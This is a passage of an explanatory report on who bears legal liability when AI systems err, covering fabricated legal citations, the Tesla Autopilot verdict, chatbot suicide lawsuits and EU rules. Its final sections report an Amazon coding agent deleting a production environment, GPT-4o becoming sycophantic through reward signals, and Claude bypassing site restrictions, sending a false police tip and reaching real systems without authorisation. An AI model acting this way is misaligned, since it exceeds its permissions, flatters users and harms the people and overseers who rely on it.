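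Courts are understandably stricter with these lawyers than the tribunal was with Moffatt. Lawyers are paid to know the law, can look up cases in databases, and owe a duty to the court. Their opponents and the judge also have to spend time on arguments that have no legal support. Moffatt was a grieving customer who asked an airline about its own rules.

Besides checking that a cited case exists, someone has to read it to find out whether the brief misdescribes it. Charlotin records a British immigration case from November 2025 that involved one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones, and ended with a referral to the bar's regulator. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new US court rule that requires filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

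Lawyers who use specialist software still need to check its answers. UNC Law Library cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that look up documents before answering. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten unrelated questions would have about an 84% chance of getting at least one hallucination (1 − 0.83¹⁰ = 0.84). The tests date from 2024, so newer versions may do better. Still, a lawyer has better reason to trust a product made for legal research than a general chatbot.

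Sanctioning a lawyer for relying on an AI tool's false answer doesn't settle whether the tool's maker did anything wrong. The maker is normally not a party to the case, and the judge is deciding whether the lawyer met a duty to the court. The lawyer might have a separate claim against the maker for selling a defective product or making misleading promises. A count of sanctions rulings therefore doesn't show that lawyers cause these failures, because it includes only the party that the court had the power to punish.

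### Have the penalties reduced the number of cases?

The count has risen quickly while penalties have accumulated.

| Date | Cases in Charlotin's database | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 | Willison |
| 29 December 2025 | 712 | Bloomberg Government |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | TinyApps |

Willison (2025) recalled hoping that publicity about an early case would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake, but 20 of the 116 cases in the database by late May 2025 came from that month alone. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that about 90% of the 712 decisions in the database came from 2025. The database grew by an average of 2.7 cases a day between the counts of 116 and 712, and by 5.3 a day from then until the June 2026 count in TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

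This shows that penalties have not stopped the problem, but not that they have no effect. Far more people may now be using AI to write legal documents, in which case the share of filings with invented cases could be falling while the total rises. The total may also be rising because judges and opposing lawyers know what to look for, and because Charlotin may add older decisions as they come to light. Like the AI Incident Database, Charlotin's database leaves out errors that somebody caught in time.

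Many of the people in the database are not lawyers. Stanford CIS left self-represented litigants out of its analysis of the US cases. They have no professional licence to lose and may never have heard of Mata. A judge can still penalise them, but a warning to the legal profession is unlikely to reach them.

### Is a chatbot its deployer's agent?

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argue in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that an AI agent is the agent of the person or organisation that deploys it, and that the law should treat it that way. A company is responsible for summaries written by people it hires, so it should also be responsible for summaries written by its chatbot. Otherwise, companies would have an incentive to replace staff with software because nobody would be liable for the software's mistakes.

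The rule fits Moffatt well because Air Canada had in effect argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also fits the lawyers, who are responsible for research they delegate to ChatGPT much as they would be for a trainee's. California has adopted part of the idea in AB 316. According to DLA Piper, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation or argue comparative fault.

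The deployer is harder to identify when a company provides an agent and a customer tells it what to do. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility if its planned shopping agent buys something the customer doesn't want. They clearly think it should, but Visa could reply that the customer deployed the agent by sending it shopping. The rule needs a further test for such cases, perhaps based on who could have prevented the mistake.

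The most serious objection comes from Judge Cason's ruling in the Walters case. According to the ABA Journal, Walters had argued that a careful company would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Under Walters's theory, OpenAI would be liable for every error ChatGPT made, "no matter the care it took". That would be strict liability, or liability without fault, but the law Cason was applying required at least negligence.

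An employer is generally liable for an employee's negligence, but an employee can be careful and still be wrong. Schneier and Sanders, who compare chatbots to human staff, write that a doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice, but this is true only if the advice fell below the standard expected of doctors. Their analogy is a good argument that a company cannot disown its chatbot, but a much weaker argument that the company should pay for every false answer.

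Courts would then have to decide what counts as reasonable care, and so far the outcome has depended heavily on who failed to produce evidence. The tribunal found Air Canada negligent after the airline offered no evidence of how it had kept its chatbot accurate. Walters lost his case against OpenAI after failing to show what a reasonable AI company would have done, and he didn't dispute the company's own expert, who described its efforts to prevent errors as industry-leading. Eric Goldman's blog notes that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it.

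The Munich court did not decide whether Google had been careless, because an order to stop requires no fault under German law. This is sensible, since the publishers needed the false claims to disappear either way, while damages could reasonably require fault. Google still faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, and SKW Schwarz reports that the court didn't think it enough to switch off one answer when the system might generate a similar one later.

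Schneier and Sanders write that liability could make some AI services unprofitable, including AI lawyers and doctors, and that they are "OK with this outcome". They estimate that Google's overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than five trillion searches a year. The true number is lower because not every search produces an overview, and they acknowledge that most errors are harmless. They leave out what people would lose if useful services closed, which matters most to those who cannot afford a human lawyer or doctor.

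A false answer can sometimes be corrected without closing the service or removing every critical answer, as in the Munich case. By the time of the judgment, a search for the publisher and the word "scam" produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to an update through machine learning.

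## How does the law divide fault when both the AI system and the person erred?

In the rulings on false answers, the reader's judgement either defeated the claim or didn't affect it. But when a defective machine and a careless person together injure somebody, courts that apply comparative fault can split the responsibility, and the best-known example involving an automated system concerns a car.

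### A third to Tesla, two thirds to the driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot helps keep a car in its lane and adjusts its speed, but the driver is supposed to keep watching the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent to look for it. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

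Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2025) reports that McGee admitted being distracted and that Tesla argued at trial that this made him entirely at fault. Angulo and the Benavides family could accept that he was careless, because they argued that Tesla had sold a car that made this kind of carelessness more dangerous than it had to be.

They named three things the car lacked: geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road; a camera to check that the driver was paying attention; and automatic braking for obstacles outside the car's lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists all three in order to attack them. *Benavides v. Tesla*, by WSHB, a law firm that defends companies, describes the second main question at trial as whether Tesla's public statements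 had suggested that Autopilot could do more than it safely could, which mattered for punitive damages. The judge had already dismissed two other claims, for a manufacturing defect and for negligent misrepresentation.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Because both tests consider what is foreseeable, a manufacturer has to allow for some customer mistakes. If Tesla could predict that drivers would look away because Autopilot was on, that inattention supports the case against the design as well as the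 case against the driver.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, so Tesla owes each claimant 33% of the compensation for their loss. Dividing the amounts Tesla owes, as reported in Claims Journal, by 0.33 gives roughly the jury's valuation of the whole loss.

| | Whole loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
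| Total compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | not divided | $200 million |
| Tesla's total bill | | $242.6 million |

Florida normally makes each party pay only its own share of the damages, so the victims could not collect McGee's 67% from Tesla, even though the company could more easily have paid it. Each percentage point of fault assigned to Tesla therefore cost it about $1.3 million.

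Jurors don't publish their reasons, but the 33% assigned to Tesla can only be a judgement about how far Tesla fell short compared with McGee. It can't measure how much of the crash Tesla caused, because an attentive driver would very probably have prevented the whole crash, and so would a geofence if the claimants were right.

### Why Tesla's bill is so much larger than its share

About four fifths of the money Tesla owes is punitive damages, which the jury did not divide by fault. These damages are meant to punish and deter. Marquette University Law School (2025) noted just after the verdict that the award might be reduced or might not survive an appeal.

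Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or amend the award. It objected that the claimants had told the jury about other Autopilot crashes and argued that one reckless driver's crash did not show that the company recklessly disregarded life, according to CarComplaints' *Benavides v. Tesla*. Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal (2026) reports.

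Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla's supporters filed their briefs on 9 July 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as undecided in August.

In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the foundation's lawyer concludes that the $200 million in punitive damages has no legal basis because the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This doesn't follow from the division of fault alone, since a company can be responsible for a third of a harm and still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment. The foundation separately argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, and that argument doesn't depend on the driver's fault.

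Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, wants the court to throw out the whole judgment. Failing that, the states want punitive damages cut to three times the compensation, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. The split of fault matters here because the court could multiply either Tesla's share of the compensation or the whole loss. Three times Tesla's $42.6 million share is about $128 million, which would reduce the total Tesla owes to about $170 million. Three times the whole loss is about $387 million, well above the $200 million in punitive damages awarded. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce uses Tesla's share when it calls the punitive award almost five times the compensation.

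The Chamber argues that the three missing features were not standard in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It also argues that braking for objects outside the lane can make a car stop unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. It adds that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system, and that no car on sale at the time would have prevented the crash.

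The point about braking seems fair. The others are weaker. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a Cadillac with a camera that monitored the driver and a system that worked only on mapped highways. So two of the three features were possible, although it is hard to know whether they would have helped a driver whose foot was on the accelerator. The Chamber also argues that Tesla did not need to warn people about distracted driving because the danger is obvious. But a person can know that looking away is dangerous in an ordinary car and still believe that this car will brake. If Tesla's marketing encouraged that belief, the risk was no longer obvious to the people who had heard the marketing.

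This case is simpler than many AI cases because McGee was not the one who got hurt. Benavides and Angulo had done nothing wrong, so none of the fault was assigned to them. In chatbot cases, the person who relied on the system is often the one who was harmed, and the claimants are that person or their family. Any fault that jurors assign to the user is then deducted from the claimants' compensation.

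### Raine v. OpenAI and the misuse defence

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI*. In August 2025 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him to harm himself, and they bring claims for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability.

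Their design argument resembles the one against Tesla. They argue that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI could already block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

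OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025, calling Adam Raine's death a tragedy and denying that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he ever used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cited his messages about reaching out to people in his life. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, summarises the filing as saying that Adam's misuse of the platform caused his actions.

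Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing" and said OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

These are two different defences. A successful denial of causation ends the case, but misuse usually does not. In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If the maker could have foreseen the misuse, the claim can continue, and the jury can count the misuse as the user's share of fault. Jurors would also have to compare Adam with a reasonably careful person of his age, not an adult.

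OpenAI would have difficulty showing that his use was unforeseeable. The company had trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal messages by suggesting help, and by its own count that happened over 100 times in this one user's history. The count is good evidence that a safeguard was working in some sense, but also that the system could recognise what the conversations were about and that OpenAI expected conversations like them. A jury could reasonably interpret it either way. A breach of the terms of use wouldn't settle whether his use was foreseeable, since a company can foresee that people will break its terms.

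### What judges have decided so far

No court has yet divided fault between a chatbot's maker and a user who died. The rulings so far are about whether and where the cases can go ahead.

In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed Megan Garcia to sue Character.AI and Google over the death of her teenage son, who she alleges had become obsessed with a chatbot. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that constitutional free speech protections barred the claim. Conway treated the chatbot as a product insofar as Garcia's claims concerned its design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle, so no jury will decide how much of the fault was theirs.

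In February 2026 the San Francisco court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him by 1 December, including a new one from a Lebanese father whose 15-year-old son died in April 2026.

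A central dispute in those cases is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, strict product liability will not apply and the families will have to prove that the company was careless, which is harder. The user's share of the fault would still be at issue, because California courts compare fault in both negligence and strict product liability cases.

Comparative fault could work very differently when the victim isn't the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a ChatGPT user, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate is suing OpenAI in federal court, and hers is suing separately in state court. Courthouse News reports that in April 2026 the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, declined OpenAI's request to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because the two suits overlapped. Both estates bring the same legal claims, including defective design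 and failure to warn. Soelberg's conduct could reduce what his own estate recovers. Adams had no part in his conversations with ChatGPT, so in her estate's case he is another wrongdoer, in roughly McGee's position.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a claim over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University by a ChatGPT user. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If that argument succeeds, jurors won't divide fault between OpenAI and the gunman, because a party with no duty can't have a share of the fault.

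### The pastor who waited

A 2026 suit fits the idea of joint harm more closely than any of these, because it involves an allegedly wrong answer and a person who accepted it. A Florida pastor alleges in the suit, filed in California, that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In a similar case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. Both accounts are allegations, and evidence at trial might contradict them.

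If the pastor's case gets to a jury, the verdict could depend on which symptoms he described, whether the chatbot asked about others, whether it ever told him to see a doctor, and what he would have done without it. A summary of the complaint isn't enough to establish these facts. If he left out symptoms, a jury could easily mistake that for carelessness, although participants in the Oxford trial often left them out too.

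The spiritual guidance could also affect how the jury divides fault. A person who takes medical advice from a chatbot despite all the warnings looks careless, but less so if the chatbot presented the advice in terms of that person's own faith. If the jury believed the chatbot did this, some of the pastor's apparent fault would be an effect of the product.

### California's AB 316

Since 1 January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It covers the company that built the system as well as a hospital or an airline that uses it.

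Under AB 316, a defendant can still raise causation and comparative fault as defences, or argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm. The statute creates no new liability, so an injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other recognised wrong.

A company that can't blame the machine can still blame the user, the deployer or the developer, so attention will probably turn towards people. In the case of the false package name, an employer whose customers sued over stolen data could not argue that its coding assistant had acted by itself, but it could blame the attacker and the assistant's developer. Blaming its own programmer would not help, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. A freelance programmer who was also the victim would have no employer to answer for their negligence, and any fault the court found on their part would reduce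 their damages.

### A European rule that depends on who got hurt

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness and expressly counts software as a product. A European court would therefore not need to decide whether software is a product or a service, which OpenAI is disputing in San Francisco.

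Article 13 of the directive has two rules for harm with more than one cause. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer's liability to the injured person stays whole. If a defect and the injured person's own fault caused it, a court may reduce the manufacturer's liability or remove it. The directive's introduction gives an example of each. An intruder who exploits a security weakness is a third party, while someone who negligently fails to install an update that would have prevented the damage may lose some or all of the compensation. (Neither rule is a novelty. The 1985 directive that this one replaces had much the same pair.)

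Suppose an AI product and its user together cause a loss of one million dollars or euros, and a court assigns 33% of the fault to the company and 67% to the user.

| Law | What the company owes if the user is hurt | What it owes if a bystander is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, for harm since late March 2023 | nothing | 330,000 |
| California | 330,000 | 330,000 to 1,000,000 |
| EU directive | anything from nothing to 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

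Florida changed its law in 2023 so that people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries recover nothing. California has no such cut-off. Its range for bystanders arises because a defendant there can owe all of a person's financial losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of losses such as pain and grief.

In the Benavides case, a manufacturer liable under the European directive would have owed the victims the whole $129 million, because McGee was a third party to the people he hit. That is three times the compensation Tesla owes in Florida. The manufacturer could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him under national law, but would have borne the loss if he couldn't pay. It would still have owed less in total than Tesla does, because the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

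The same overreliance can reduce compensation in one European case and not in another. If a doctor trusts a faulty diagnostic program and a patient is harmed, the doctor is a third party and the program's maker owes the patient full compensation. If the patient had used the same program at home and made the same mistake, a court could reduce the award. There is a decent reason for the difference, since the patient in the first case did nothing wrong and shouldn't have to pursue two parties for the money. But it means the size of an award doesn't show how much a court thought the user was to blame.

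The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It would not have helped Moffatt, who lost only money, or Walters, who complained of harm to his reputation. It also may not cover every dangerous answer, because its introduction says that information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper was not a defective product because it printed a health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. If a chatbot gave the same advice, a claimant would argue that the software was defective because it produces such answers, and its maker would reply that the harm came from the information. European courts will have to choose between these arguments, and the pastor's case would have been a good test if it had happened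 in Europe.

### Automation bias in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act aims to prevent harm from the same mistakes. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

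This makes addressing automation bias part of the developer's job, at least on paper. But "remain aware" is a modest requirement, because a person can be aware of a tendency and still have it. Article 26 also requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The individual overseer has no matching duty to resist automation bias.

Article 14 could affect who pays damages under the Product Liability Directive. The directive requires a court to presume that a product is defective if the injured person shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, though the maker can try to rebut this. A system that gave its overseers no way to question its output would probably break Article 14. The maker would then have to rebut the presumption even if the overseer had been careless.

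The high-risk duties, including Article 14, were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So for almost a year, Europeans will be able to sue under the new product rules but not to rely on Article 14.

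### How people assign blame in experiments

Statutes can require jurors to divide fault but can't set the machine's share. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied how much fault a machine deserves in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, using hypothetical accidents in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. The main driver controlled the car, and the second could step in. Either could be a person or a machine, so the pairings included a machine driving under human supervision and the reverse.

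The accidents were of two main kinds. In one, the main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. Only the second driver made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both were at fault. When a person and a machine shared control in these cases, participants blamed the machine less. Its mistake was the same, but the human's mistake seemed to reduce the blame it received.

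Awad and colleagues concluded that juries may be too lenient on faulty machines if they set the safety standards for such cars case by case, and that national regulation may be needed. McGee's 67% fits their finding that people blame the human more, but it would also fit unbiased jurors who thought that a man looking for his phone at 62 mph was twice as much at fault as the carmaker. The $200 million is harder to reconcile with leniency. The trial jury had heard two weeks of evidence about Tesla's design decisions and marketing, whereas the study's participants read a short description with no company to be angry with.

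In another experiment, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and the patient had suffered serious harm. The researchers told some participants that the radiologist had used no AI, others that an AI system had also missed the problem, and others that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed. The participants then decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

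| What the AI did | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| Missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| Found the problem | 73% | 79% |

Participants judged the radiologist much more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right. In cases of joint harm (the second row), where the AI and the radiologist both missed the same thing, they judged the radiologist nearly as harshly as one who had worked alone. The small differences between the first two rows could be due to chance.

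Information about the AI's accuracy changed some of these judgements. For the brain bleed, when participants learned that half of the AI's alarms were false, the share siding with the patient against a radiologist who had overruled the AI fell from 73% to 49%. When the AI had also missed the bleed, and participants learned that it was wrong in only 1% of the scans it cleared, the share fell from 50% to 34%, presumably because they thought a bleed missed by such a good system must have been hard to see. The effects were smaller for lung cancer and could have been due to chance. A lawyer defending a radiologist would therefore want to present the AI's error rates as evidence.

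The participants could not assign part of the blame to the AI's maker, because they were asked only about the radiologist. In a real comparative fault case, the maker might also be a defendant, and the jury might then be more lenient with the radiologist. Until that happens, a radiologist who wants to avoid a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI whenever it flags a scan, even when it is probably wrong. Patients would then undergo unnecessary scans and biopsies, and a jury deciding a missed-diagnosis case would not consider that harm.

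## How do AI companies explain failures of their own tools?

A company defending a lawsuit has a reason to blame the user, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. Companies also explain failures when nobody has sued them, in blog posts and statements to journalists. Amazon has attributed two such failures to mistakes by its own staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic have each published accounts that name their own model as a cause.

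### The Cost Explorer outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has a tool called Cost Explorer that shows customers their spending. In mid-December 2025 it stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the interruption lasted 13 hours and followed changes by Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make the changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

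Amazon responded with a public post that blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

| | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What Kiro did | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirmed nor denied a deletion |
| Why nothing stopped it | Kiro had its operator's permissions, and no second person had to approve the change | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
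| Extent | 13 hours, on a system that customers use | Brief, one service in one region, no customer enquiries |
| Other incidents | At least one more, with the coding tool Amazon Q Developer | None that affected AWS |

In its post, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon therefore acknowledges that the event happened but denies that it affected AWS. Nobody has published enough detail to show whether the AI tool caused it.

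The two sides' accounts of the December outage conflict less than their headlines suggest. Assuming the newspaper's sources are right about the deletion, Cost Explorer would have kept running if Kiro had chosen a less drastic repair, if the engineer's role had not allowed the deletion, or if a colleague had reviewed the plan and rejected it. On that account, the outage depended on both Kiro's decision to delete and the permissions that let it do so.

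Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". That is true, and a good reason to fix the permissions, but permissions alone don't delete anything. Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but even if they aren't, an AI tool could still have made this one.

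Kiro may not have made a mistake, though. Engineers often delete and rebuild test systems, and Amazon has not published what the engineer asked for. If the engineer asked for a rebuild, or approved one without reading the plan, Amazon's description looks much more plausible. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. Amazon has not said publicly whether Kiro asked this time, or whether somebody had switched the requests off.

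"User error" also doesn't specify who made the error. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have set up the role or known how much it allowed. In TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*, Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, says engineers shouldn't have that much access without peer review, "AI or not". This supports Amazon's view that access was the problem, but it puts the responsibility on whoever decides how AWS grants access.

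Amazon developed Kiro, deployed it and employed the person using it, so blaming the user meant blaming its own employee rather than its own product. Managers had also contributed to the reliance on Kiro. They had set a goal of 80% weekly use and were tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The failure affected customers in the region who wanted to see their bills, and it probably did them little harm. Afterwards AWS trained staff and made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The Decoder argues that these measures fit poorly with the claim of user error. I see little conflict, since peer review is a normal remedy for human mistakes. It would also catch a bad plan from an agent, so the remedy is poor evidence for either account of the cause.

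### Bad advice from an old wiki

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, including a six-hour failure that locked customers out of checkout. Amazon said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

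An Amazon engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an old wiki page, which is almost a definition of overreliance. Yet Amazon wrote that "the cause was unrelated to AI" and that its systems had allowed a "user error to have broader impact than it should have". The first claim is hard to accept, because the engineer would presumably have acted differently if the tool had given correct advice or warned that the page was old. Amazon could fairly have said that AI was only one of the causes, along with the engineer's trust, the neglected wiki and the missing limits on how far a mistake could spread.

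Amazon's narrower claim, that none of the incidents involved code written by AI, holds up better. Early press reports had suggested otherwise, and a company correcting that error might easily go too far and deny that AI had any role.

Amazon's staff seem to have described the events differently internally. The Financial Times, which saw two versions of an internal document, reported that the first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting where the document was to be discussed. Whoever deleted it may have been trying to protect the tools or correcting a mistake. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of the site's infrastructure, also wrote that good practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical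 systems. Amazon says it updated its internal guidance, but denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI.

### OpenAI withdraws an update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which made the model much more sycophantic. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

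During part of its training, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

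OpenAI then missed the problem in testing. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but the release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reaction and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility", although it could have pointed out that users had asked for flattery by rewarding it. Most of its explanation is about choices its staff made in training, testing and release, so it blamed more than the model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the model's flattery went against the company's published specification, which has a section on avoiding sycophancy.

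It's harder to say who was harmed. VentureBeat (2025) mentions widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas, and OpenAI concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, but OpenAI didn't identify anyone who was hurt or estimate how many people had acted on bad advice. A bad update was easier to admit because, unlike in *Raine*, there was no particular victim.

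OpenAI restored the old version and promised to test for sycophancy before each release. It also promised to block launches over problems such as hallucination and deception, even when users like the new model. It planned to let people choose among several default personalities, which is reasonable for matters of taste, but users who want flattery will have trouble guarding against it.

### Claude on real websites

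Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, or worked around restrictions on access to data and web pages. Anthropic made Claude the subject of each description and had no outside user to blame, because the actions took place in its own tests and internal work.

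If anyone was harmed, it was the organisations that ran the websites, which included US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said that the real-world impact was minimal and that it had told each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account of the impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude sent a police department a false tip about a homicide. Nobody seems to have acted on the tip, so the failure didn't depend on anyone trusting the model, though police would have had to spend time on the tip if they had believed it.

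*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This changes the model's environment but not the model itself. It is a sensible first step, because a company can remove access in a day but may need months to train a behaviour out of a model. Still, if the access was dangerous, the people who granted it were part of the cause, like whoever gave the AWS engineer such a broad role.

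Anthropic had been more explicit about this in August, after more serious incidents. During security tests, Claude models had reached the internet because a test environment run by another company was misconfigured, and had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

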